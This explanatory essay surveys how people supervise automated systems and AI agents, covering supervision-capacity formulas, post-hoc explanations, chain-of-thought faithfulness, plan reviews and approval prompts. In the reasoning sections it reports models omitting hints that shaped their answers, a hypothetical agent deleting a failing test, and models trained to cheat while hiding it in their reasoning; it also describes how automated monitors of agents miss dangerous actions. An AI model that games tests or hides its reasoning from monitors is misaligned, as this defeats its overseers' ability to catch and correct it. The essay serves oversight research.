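### How often people step in when software fails

Software companies automate much of their operations, and their incident reports offer a rough test of whether people are still needed. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) used the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 such reports. A search for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "retry storm" (a flood of requests from programs trying again) produced 459 reports, which Nash narrowed to 189. Nash then coded whether the automation in each had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered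 the repair or helped to solve it.

People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents. These incidents were serious enough to write up, and in most of them someone had to work out what the automation was doing and correct the situation. The figure doesn't measure how often automation fails, because a company is unlikely to report a fault that its software corrected in two seconds. It also doesn't show that the interventions were difficult.

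Nash connects this to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed that fixing a system is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally. Automation handles the normal running, so the person who must fix the system gets less practice at both running and fixing it.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study human-robot interaction have put the trade-off into a formula. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The number of robots one person can run, known as fan-out, is

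agents per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, one supervisor can manage six agents. While the supervisor spends two minutes on one agent, the other five keep working, and each agent gets attention every 12 minutes.

If the supervisor adds a minute of checking to each visit, interaction time rises to three minutes, and this extra observation reduces the number of agents one supervisor can manage to about four (10 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4.3). The number returns to six if the check catches misunderstandings early enough for the agent to run well for 15 minutes (15 ÷ 3 + 1). Checking that only reassures the supervisor lowers the number without extending the time an agent can run well.

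More neglect time is not always an improvement either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can increase it just by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves.

The supervisor's trust also affects how many agents they can run. If each agent can work alone for ten minutes but the supervisor trusts it for only four, they can run three agents instead of six. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The wider the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate, the further people fell below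 the theoretical maximum. A display that accurately shows an agent's limits could narrow that gap, so it might increase the number of agents a person can supervise even though it takes time to read.

### Agents that wait for attention

In the basic formula, the supervisor notices every problem immediately and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an agent spends waiting:

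agents per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If an agent in the first example waits three minutes on average, the number of agents one supervisor can handle drops from six to three (10 ÷ 5 + 1). If an extra minute of checking eliminated the wait, the number would rise to about four, even if the agent ran no longer between visits.

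Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them in the military or training as officers. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to strike targets within set times. Three people used each of four versions of the planning display. One showed the schedule as a table, and another as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

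Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for operators to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds in a queue. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent. The reduction was smallest with the most automated display, but it remained because operators still overlooked drones that needed them.

The suggestions were meant to protect users' attention, but the display that offered them did badly when the workload was high. Its users became fixated on rearranging the schedule to remove future busy periods and lost track of what the drones were doing at the time. This result is only suggestive, because just three people used each display.

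Even with waiting time included, the formula is best read as an upper limit. Six agents at two minutes each would occupy the supervisor for all 12 minutes of the cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below 70 per cent would leave time for about four agents.

The formula also assumes that the agents are identical and independent. In practice, two robots may block the same corridor, and two software agents may edit the same file. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction takes more effort as the number of agents grows, because the supervisor has more to remember about each. The formula measures only whether performance is acceptable, so it does not distinguish an agent that sometimes needs a small correction from one that sometimes deletes a month's records.

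### When should an agent interrupt?

To answer an agent's question, the supervisor has to leave other work, understand the agent's situation and afterwards find their place again. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the time this switching takes, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has mentally moved from one drone to another. But practitioners notice the disruption, and a list of their complaints in Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, includes the plea to stop interrupting them when they are busiest.

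If each answer takes a minute and each interruption adds two more, five questions take 15 minutes asked separately and seven asked together. But an agent that saves up its questions must either wait or continue on a guess. Suppose a guess has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, which would waste 30 minutes of the supervisor's time. Guessing then wastes six minutes on average, so a three-minute question is worth asking. If the chance of error is 5 per cent, guessing wastes a minute and a half on average, and the agent should carry on and record the assumption. This comparison works only if the agent can estimate its own chance of error, and language models tend to be overconfident about that.

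The supervisor may also be away. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) criticises the common assumption in earlier work that whoever receives a question will answer it promptly. An agent needs a plan for when no one answers, and the right plan depends on the consequences of the delay. A software agent waiting for someone to choose chart colours can finish the rest of the report. If it needs permission to delete the source data, it should wait, however long that takes.

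Supervisors can also step in too soon. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* concerns swarms, large groups of simple robots that settle gradually into a formation. Earlier research had found that a swarm sometimes reaches a new goal faster if the supervisor waits before redirecting it. To judge how long to wait, the supervisor needs some idea of how the swarm will develop, so the timing of a correction depends on observability too.

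### Supervising several language-model agents

For language-model agents, the number of agents running at once is a poor measure of what a supervisor achieves. Suppose an agent takes an hour to write a piece of software and a person takes 15 minutes to review it. The formula gives five agents, but only two if a faster model does the same work in 15 minutes. The supervisor approves four pieces an hour in both cases, because reviewing is the bottleneck.

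The easiest way to approve more is to review less carefully. Suppose one piece in ten has a serious fault, a 15-minute review catches 80 per cent of those faults, and a five-minute skim catches 30 per cent. In a 40-hour week:

| Review | Pieces approved or sent back | Serious faults missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes, catching 80% | 160 | About 3 |
| 5 minutes, catching 30% | 480 | About 34 |
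| 5 minutes with better evidence, catching 80% | 480 | About 10 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Skimming triples the output and lets through more than ten times as many faults. Good observability would have to achieve the result in the last row, for example by showing what changed, which tests ran and which parts the agent was unsure of. Supervision would then take less effort without getting worse, and the requirement would serve the same purpose as autonomy.

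The time saved may be spent on more work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", formulated by Woods and Erik Hollnagel, which holds that people use every improvement to do more work at a faster pace. A manager who learns that a review now takes five minutes may assign more agents. Even in the last row, three times as many faults get through as in the first, because there is three times as much work.

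Experience with an agent may also become out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that a model update, a new tool or a change in what the agent remembers can alter how the "same" agent behaves, sometimes without its user knowing. A supervisor who has learned over several months to leave an agent alone for an hour may then be relying on a neglect time that no longer applies. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it suggests checking more often for a while after any such change.

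Another agent could do some of the reviewing. If it caught half of the 34 faults that a skimming supervisor would miss each week, 17 would remain, and the extra review would take little human time. But Woods warns that people who monitor automation that monitors other automation need new kinds of observability. The supervisor would have to know what the reviewing agent had checked and what it tends to miss, particularly if both agents use the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes.

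## Can explanations after the fact replace observability?

A supervisor who has no time to watch an agent can ask afterward why it acted as it did. The answer is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the decision, often by a separate program. If such explanations were good enough, designers could drop much of what observability requires, and supervisors would only have to read about the decisions that looked wrong.

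*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives an example that shows what would be lost if explanations after the fact replaced observability. Mud on a self-driving car's sensors may lead its software to mistake a clear road for one full of obstacles. Suppose the mud is on a camera lens, and a remote supervisor can see the camera's picture with a box around everything the software has classified as an obstacle. One box surrounds a brown smear that stays in the same corner while the road and the other cars move past. The supervisor can soon tell that the smear is on the lens, perhaps before the car brakes unnecessarily in heavy traffic.

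Without that display, the supervisor learns of the problem when the car stops. The explanation might be that the software detected a stationary obstacle 15 metres ahead and was 94 per cent confident. This may accurately describe what the software computed, but it repeats the software's mistake. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that automation cannot reliably determine when it is out of step with the world, so people need a way to notice this themselves.

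An explanation is more useful the next day, when an engineer can compare it with others. Among the explanations for 300 unnecessary stops, the engineer may find 40 in which the supposed obstacle was in the same corner of the picture. A supervisor watching one car would have missed that pattern.

### What explanations are good for

Many people who need to understand a decision were not there when the system made it. They include a loan applicant who wants to appeal, an auditor, and a trainee learning what the system tends to get wrong. *Beyond the black box in healthcare operations*, a review of AI in hospital operations, distinguishes a charge nurse, who needs to know the current bottlenecks, the uncertainty and the actions to take now, from a quality-improvement officer, who needs trends, audit trails and a record of how often staff overrode the system.

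Explanations can also help a supervisor who is about to act on a system's advice. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest that seeing how the system reached its answer can make people less fixated on an answer they expected and can help them reconcile a surprising one with their own view.

The other argument for explanations is that some systems have no inner state a person could usefully watch. Early AI programs did have one. Clancey (2019) recalls that expert-system projects in the 1970s treated explanation as an obvious design requirement. MYCIN, a program from that period that recommended antibiotics, could answer "why?" by citing the rule it was applying, which actually determined its next step. A neural network has millions or billions of numbers instead of rules. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) sees no prospect of reading an intelligible line of reasoning from the activity of its artificial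 neurons, which is one reason researchers turned to post-hoc methods. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) adds that anyone with a network's architecture and weights can observe it completely and still learn little. Such a network would count as observable in control theory, but not for a supervisor's purposes.

This argument is right about neurons, but a supervisor rarely needs to see them. The box around the smear shows what the network has detected in the picture, which is enough to catch the error.

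### An explanation can describe a different process

A common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simpler one that imitates it and describe the simpler one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful to the original model. If the simple model matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches for 95 people out of 100, the other five get reasons for a decision that the system did not make. Even the 95 may get the wrong reasons, because two models can reject the same applicant on different grounds.

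Rudin wants designers to use models that people can understand directly, and thinks they often perform as well as black boxes. Such a model is a serious alternative for a credit score built from a dozen facts about each applicant. No one has yet built one that can do the work of a large language model, so people who supervise language-model agents don't have that choice.

A sceptical blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), considers the pragmatic reply that even a meaningless explanation has some value if it leads people to better decisions. The post calls this a shaky basis for a research programme. The reply also makes the value of explanations depend entirely on experiments with users.

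### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In an influential early test by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. Some participants saw only the advice and the system's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the system's advice.

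People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues chose an AI roughly as accurate as a human because earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. When an AI is much more accurate than the person, simply agreeing with it more often raises the person's score. In their study, where the AI lacked that advantage, the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared.

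Later evidence is mixed. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations helped people follow complex steps and improved their accuracy, and others in which people ignored them or became anchored to a wrong conclusion. In one experiment, even explanations with no real content affected how much people trusted a system. One plausible way to reconcile these results is that explanations help people catch errors when they make an answer easier to check. For example, people can easily check a maze solution by following a drawn line to the exit, but a list of influential words gives them little help in judging whether a review is sarcastic.

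### Showing the machine's focus beside the data

Explanations of image classifiers are often heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. A heatmap can appear while the system works, so it might seem to provide both explanation and observability.

Explanations after the fact can expose a bad reason for a right answer. The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024) describes a model from Brown University that predicts from a slide of tissue whether a tumour carries a particular mutation. The model was usually right, but when the researchers compared its predictions for individual cells with the known answers, they found that it was relying on signs of inflammation, which is only weakly linked to the mutation and often has nothing to do with cancer. On one slide, it correctly concluded that the mutation was absent but marked some cells as having it. However, a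 doctor with a new patient would not have known answers for each cell to check against.

On its own, a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the heatmap supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether heatmaps helped people who were developing image models, and included an artificial "oracle" map designed to make the answer easy to see. None of the maps significantly improved people's decisions, although they did help people describe the models more accurately. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues consider heatmaps of little value to people unfamiliar with deep learning and propose that systems explain images as experts do to one another or to apprentices.

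Jalaeian and colleagues instead propose a display that would show the state of the world, the machine's interpretation of it, and how the two differ. It would put the machine's output beside the data it used, the data it did not use, and its current priorities. In their hospital example, some marathon runners have resting heart rates below the alarm threshold, so the alarm keeps sounding. "Heart rate below 50" explains the alarm correctly, but a graph showing that the patient's rate is normally 44 lets a nurse see that the threshold is wrong for this person. The designers did not build the alarm to convey that.

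Rayo, Horwood and colleagues reported in 2022 that alarms shown in context help people judge whether an automated system suits the situation, even if nobody can explain its inner workings. Morey and Rayo (2024) applied the same principle, which they called "situated interpretation and data", to showing when a machine doesn't fit the situation it is in. The principle is less well tested as general guidance. Jalaeian and colleagues revised their fourteen design rules after feedback from 8 practitioners and then another 13, but they say the rules still need evaluation in practice.

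### Where a model's written reasoning belongs

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text appears during the work, like a display, but reads like an explanation. A supervisor needs to know which it resembles more.

A model's written reasoning does affect its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, which processed the hints as if they had written them. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers. When the researchers asked the models afterwards what had influenced them, the models systematically left the hints out. Someone who relied on these explanations would have missed the hint that changed the answer, which they could have found by reading the reasoning.

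A model's written reasoning can be incomplete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the study, the models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

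Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. They cannot easily inspect that process, so they look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one such inconsistency, in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. It might agree that one river is longer than another and then agree that it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

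*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) examines reasoning sentence by sentence and concludes that models settle on an answer early, then explain it. If the answer is fixed by the tenth sentence, the next forty are in effect a post-hoc explanation, even though they appear before the answer. A supervisor cannot tell from the text where the reasoning ends and the explanation begins.

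Supervision may not require complete faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can detect what matters from the reasoning. Suppose an agent that is supposed to repair a program deletes a failing test instead. If its reasoning mentions the deletion, a supervisor can catch it, even if the stated motive is wrong. If the reasoning accurately describes every other edit but omits the deletion, it may look faithful but won't help the supervisor catch the problem. The review reports that monitorability varies sharply between families of models.

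The hint experiments may also overstate the problem. A model can copy a hinted answer without any working, so it has little need to write the hint down. In a 2025 article cited by *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such omissions. A hint is much harder to leave out when it is complicated and the model has to work through it to use it. Dangerous actions by an agent often take several steps that need this kind of working.

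This advantage is easily lost. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models produced harmless-looking reasoning while behaving harmfully. In those experiments, penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to cheat without writing about it. Developers who want to use reasoning as a display therefore have to be careful about training models to produce reasoning that looks good.

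Written reasoning is best treated as partial evidence from inside the process. A suspicious sentence deserves attention, but the absence of one proves little.

### What long reasoning does to its readers

Even faithful reasoning is useful only if people can read it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four studies of 25 people each. One group read DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, and the other three read summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or program-generated reasoning known to be correct. The raw reasoning was the hardest to interpret and took the most effort. Readers also thought the summaries and later explanations were more faithful, although these were further removed from what the model had done, so people's impressions are evidently a poor test of faithfulness.

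In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in long reasoning complained that repetition, abrupt jumps and self-corrections made it hard to connect premises to conclusions. They often ended up checking steps against a web search or their own knowledge. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study of the short waits while an agent works. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, but most of the 12 found its trace illegible.

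Pu and colleagues cite the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which measured the effect on performance. 559 people solved ten LSAT-style problems with an AI chat. One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer, a step meant to encourage them to think for themselves. The researchers had predicted that seeing any reasoning would improve scores.

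| Average result | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The AI was right on five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored five. People who saw the full reasoning did barely better than that, yet thought they had done as well as everyone else. In all three groups, people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

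The result for full reasoning calls for some caution. The other two groups used GPT-5, which does not reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers gave this group a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They picked problems on which the two models performed equally well, but participants could chat freely with the AI, and the models may have differed in other ways. The hidden answer was another difference. The comparison between the two GPT-5 groups is cleaner, and it showed that summaries raised trust without improving scores. Similarly, people in the transparency experiments sometimes trusted an agent more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

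Fernandes and colleagues recommend that interfaces prompt users for their own reasoning before showing the model's. That might help someone solving ten logic problems, but a supervisor overseeing ten agents would end up doing the agents' work.

### What each can do that the other cannot

Watching an agent lets people stop a mistake before it takes effect. One of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. Even a flawless explanation afterward would not have recovered the time lost by letting the agent continue.

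Watching an agent doesn't show what it would have done in a different case. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know whether a smaller one would have been approved, and finding out requires running the model again afterwards with a smaller amount. Explanations after the fact can also inform people who could not have watched the agent, and bring together cases that no single supervisor saw.

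Explanations after the fact are more trustworthy when they can be checked against an independent record. After China Airlines 006, investigators could check the crew's account of the minutes before the dive against the flight recorder, which had stored the position of the control wheel. A comparable record for a language-model agent would include the files and pages it opened before each decision. If the agent says it chose a supplier on price, but the record shows that it never opened the price list, its supervisor can reject the explanation without knowing anything about the agent's neural network.

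## Do plan reviews and approval prompts give people control of AI agents?

A language-model agent can ask the user to review its decisions before it acts, when mistakes are still easy to correct. Current products do this with plan reviews, approval prompts and checkpoints. In a plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user edits or accepts the list before work starts. An approval prompt pauses the agent before a single action, such as deleting a file, until the user allows or refuses it. A checkpoint is a pause between stages, where the user can inspect the results so far before the agent builds on them.

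Plan reviews and approval prompts are forms of management by consent. Airline pilots preferred this arrangement, but in simulators they often agreed to changes they had not noticed.

### One coding task and one purchase

Suppose a developer in early 2026 asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a login bug and then clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code). By default, Claude Code needed the developer's approval for every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so the developer could not leave a long job unattended.

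Since 14 August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains, new sessions on its individual and team plans start in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out which actions this model checks. The rules would apply to the developer's task roughly like this:

| The agent's step | What happens |
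| --- | --- |
| Searches and reads the code | It goes ahead, because reading changes nothing |
| Edits a file in the project | It goes ahead, because the developer can review and undo the edit |
| Runs the tests | The reviewing model checks the command and would normally allow it |
| Deletes branches on a shared server | The reviewing model blocks it, because the developer may have meant only the local ones |

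The last row is based on a real incident at Anthropic. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Users still get a prompt for every purchase. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can send email and buy things, in September 2026, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control several at once. In November, OpenAI added a wallet, in which the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the agent never gets the actual card details and that the buyer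 keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes.

This prompt is well placed because it appears just before payment and shows what the user is agreeing to. According to AARP, an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, once spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and a screen with the total would have given its user a chance to object. But a fingerprint shows only that the cardholder is present, not that they have read the list. OpenAI also expects people to delegate more of the process over time.

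Email is harder to protect, since nobody can take back a message after a stranger has read it. ChatGPT's agent asks the user before sending one. OpenAI's help page also describes a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain websites.

### Plausible plans mislead people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing a plan helps. The analysis covers 248 online participants, who each completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

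Three of the plans were flawed, all for tasks that people considered relatively risky: exchanging currencies, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and touring Japan were correct. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

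The table shows how often the agent got the right result in three of the tasks and overall:

| Task | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currencies | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. It always missed a transaction unless someone split the step, and few people did. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it made the results worse. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have caught that error because the agent made it later, while carrying out the plan.

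The overall differences were not statistically significant. People who took part in planning found the work more demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plan.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and current models write much better plans. Better plans need less review, but reviewing them may be harder, because errors are less obvious in a convincing plan and a careless edit can do more damage. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. They could not return to the plan once the agent had started.

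### Shared plans and checkpoints

People are probably better at telling an agent what they want than at finding faults in its method. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent starts browsing. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one, the user can change that step. In a study with 12 people, participants often edited plans, usually to add preferences like this.

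To measure the benefit, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the user with a language model that had a human-written guide to each of 162 research questions. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of the tasks, when the agent had none, and this could account for much of the gain.

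The prototype decides whether to ask for approval based on whether the user could undo the action. The agent must ask before uploading a file, which the developers marked as always irreversible, but not before scrolling, which they marked as never irreversible. Clicking a button might be either, so a separate model decides each case. Four of the 12 participants wanted prompts for payments, and one each mentioned emails and subscriptions, but six thought adding an item to a shopping cart did not need one. Some were annoyed at having to approve plan changes they had requested. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, which is reasonable because a person who refuses an action usually has a better one in mind.

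*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the user more choice about where the agent stops. The system puts a plan inside a researcher's working document and assigns each step to either the agent or the researcher. A researcher might let the agent search for papers, remove the irrelevant ones, and only then let it write a summary. The plan can change after each step, so people can judge actual results at a checkpoint, which He's participants could not do when they reviewed a plan.

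Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat interface. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer the agent, and chat a 3. Ease of use did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 15 per cent of the session correcting the agent's output, compared with 3 per cent with chat. But they rated the results equally useful, so the extra control did not clearly produce better work.

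Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the laboratory, most had handed nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and the main new idea. Several also kept a good intermediate result and reran only the steps after it. These are small studies of experts who enjoy looking at intermediate results, and people using an agent for an errand such as booking a plumber may not want any checkpoints.

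### Asking questions before the work starts

A user who cannot judge a plan may still be able to answer questions about it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues tested this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) with people who wanted a website but didn't know how to specify one. Their system breaks the project into topics, such as page layout or login methods, and asks the user to choose from or rank a few options for each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". Each answer shapes the later questions, and at the end the system writes a specification.

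The researchers scored each specification by the share of the user's requirements it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, structured questions raised the score from 0.36 to 0.55, a relative gain of 54 per cent over open-ended conversation. But open-ended conversation is a weak baseline, because it scored lower than asking no questions (0.46). Compared with asking no questions, structured questions raised the score by about 19 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, under 4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 39 per cent with GPT-5.

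A language model that had the full list of requirements simulated nearly all these users, whereas real customers often work out their requirements by seeing a result they dislike. In the only human test, which involved one non-expert and ten cases, the specification also improved as the person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can also carry an early misunderstanding through all the later steps.

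### Does an approved plan bind the agent?

Approving a plan gives the user control only if the agent then follows it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this with simulated office projects. The user changed the plan partway through, and the agent had to perform each step once, when the user asked for it, and skip cancelled steps.

One open-weight model, without extended reasoning, completed 38 per cent of the projects without error with only the conversation as a guide. Including an accurate checklist in every message raised this to 55 per cent. Telling the agent at each turn what the plan required raised it to 84 per cent, and using a separate program to block any action that contradicted the plan raised it to 98 per cent. In one case, the agent noted that the checklist already marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

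These differences narrowed when the same model could reason before each turn. Enforcement can also do harm when the program incorrectly determines what the plan requires, as it did in another test where the agent had to recognise the right moment to act from a loose description. Still, a user who clicks "Accept" on a list of steps probably assumes that something makes the agent follow them, whereas many systems only add the list to the text the model reads.

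### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier engineering account put the figure at 93 per cent. These rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer would still approve 98 of every 100 commands if two were dangerous.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of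 the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts disabled. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. This suggests that people loosen their controls with experience, although the figures don't follow the same people over time.

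Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for its own replacement for approval prompts, and testers in someone else's practice environment have little to lose. Evidence from other researchers is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Participants in He's study trusted flawed plans even though they hadn't faced a long series of prompts that might have tired them. One of the 12 users in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, which defeated the purpose of the task, but decided to trust it anyway.

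### Can a system choose the right ten prompts?

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. Suppose an agent produces 100 prompts, two of them for harmful actions, and careful reading always reveals the harm. The expected number of harmful actions caught is

harmful actions × share that reach the user × share the user reads carefully

Suppose two of 100 prompts ask the user to approve harmful actions, and the user catches a harmful action whenever they read its prompt carefully. A user who gets all 100 prompts and reads one in ten carefully will catch 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful actions on average. If the system sends only ten prompts, including both harmful ones, and the user reads nine in ten carefully, they will catch 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 on average, nine times as many.

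This depends on which prompts the user sees. Ten chosen at random would include 0.2 harmful actions on average, and the user would catch 0.18, slightly fewer than before. But a usable filter already exists in the fast first stage of auto mode's two-stage reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, that stage flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Applied to these 100 prompts, it would pick about eight harmless actions and 1.9 of the two harmful ones. A user who read nine in ten of those prompts would catch 1.7 harmful actions.

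The estimate for missed actions is based on only 52 real cases, all from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are likely to be the hardest to detect.

The assumption that people read prompts carefully is weaker. Anthropic's testers caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. At that rate, a user shown the same ten prompts would catch 0.3 harmful actions, not 1.7. A rare prompt that explains what could go wrong might get more attention than a routine one. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though many of those rejections may be matters of taste.

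People also catch few of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer misses. In the experiment, the reviewer let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, or 5 per cent.

In practice, Anthropic passes the actions selected by the first stage to a slower model instead of a person. This second check reduces wrongly blocked actions to 0.4 per cent but raises missed dangerous ones to 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, so asking them a short question about that would use their attention better than asking them to assess a command.

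### What can replace the prompts?

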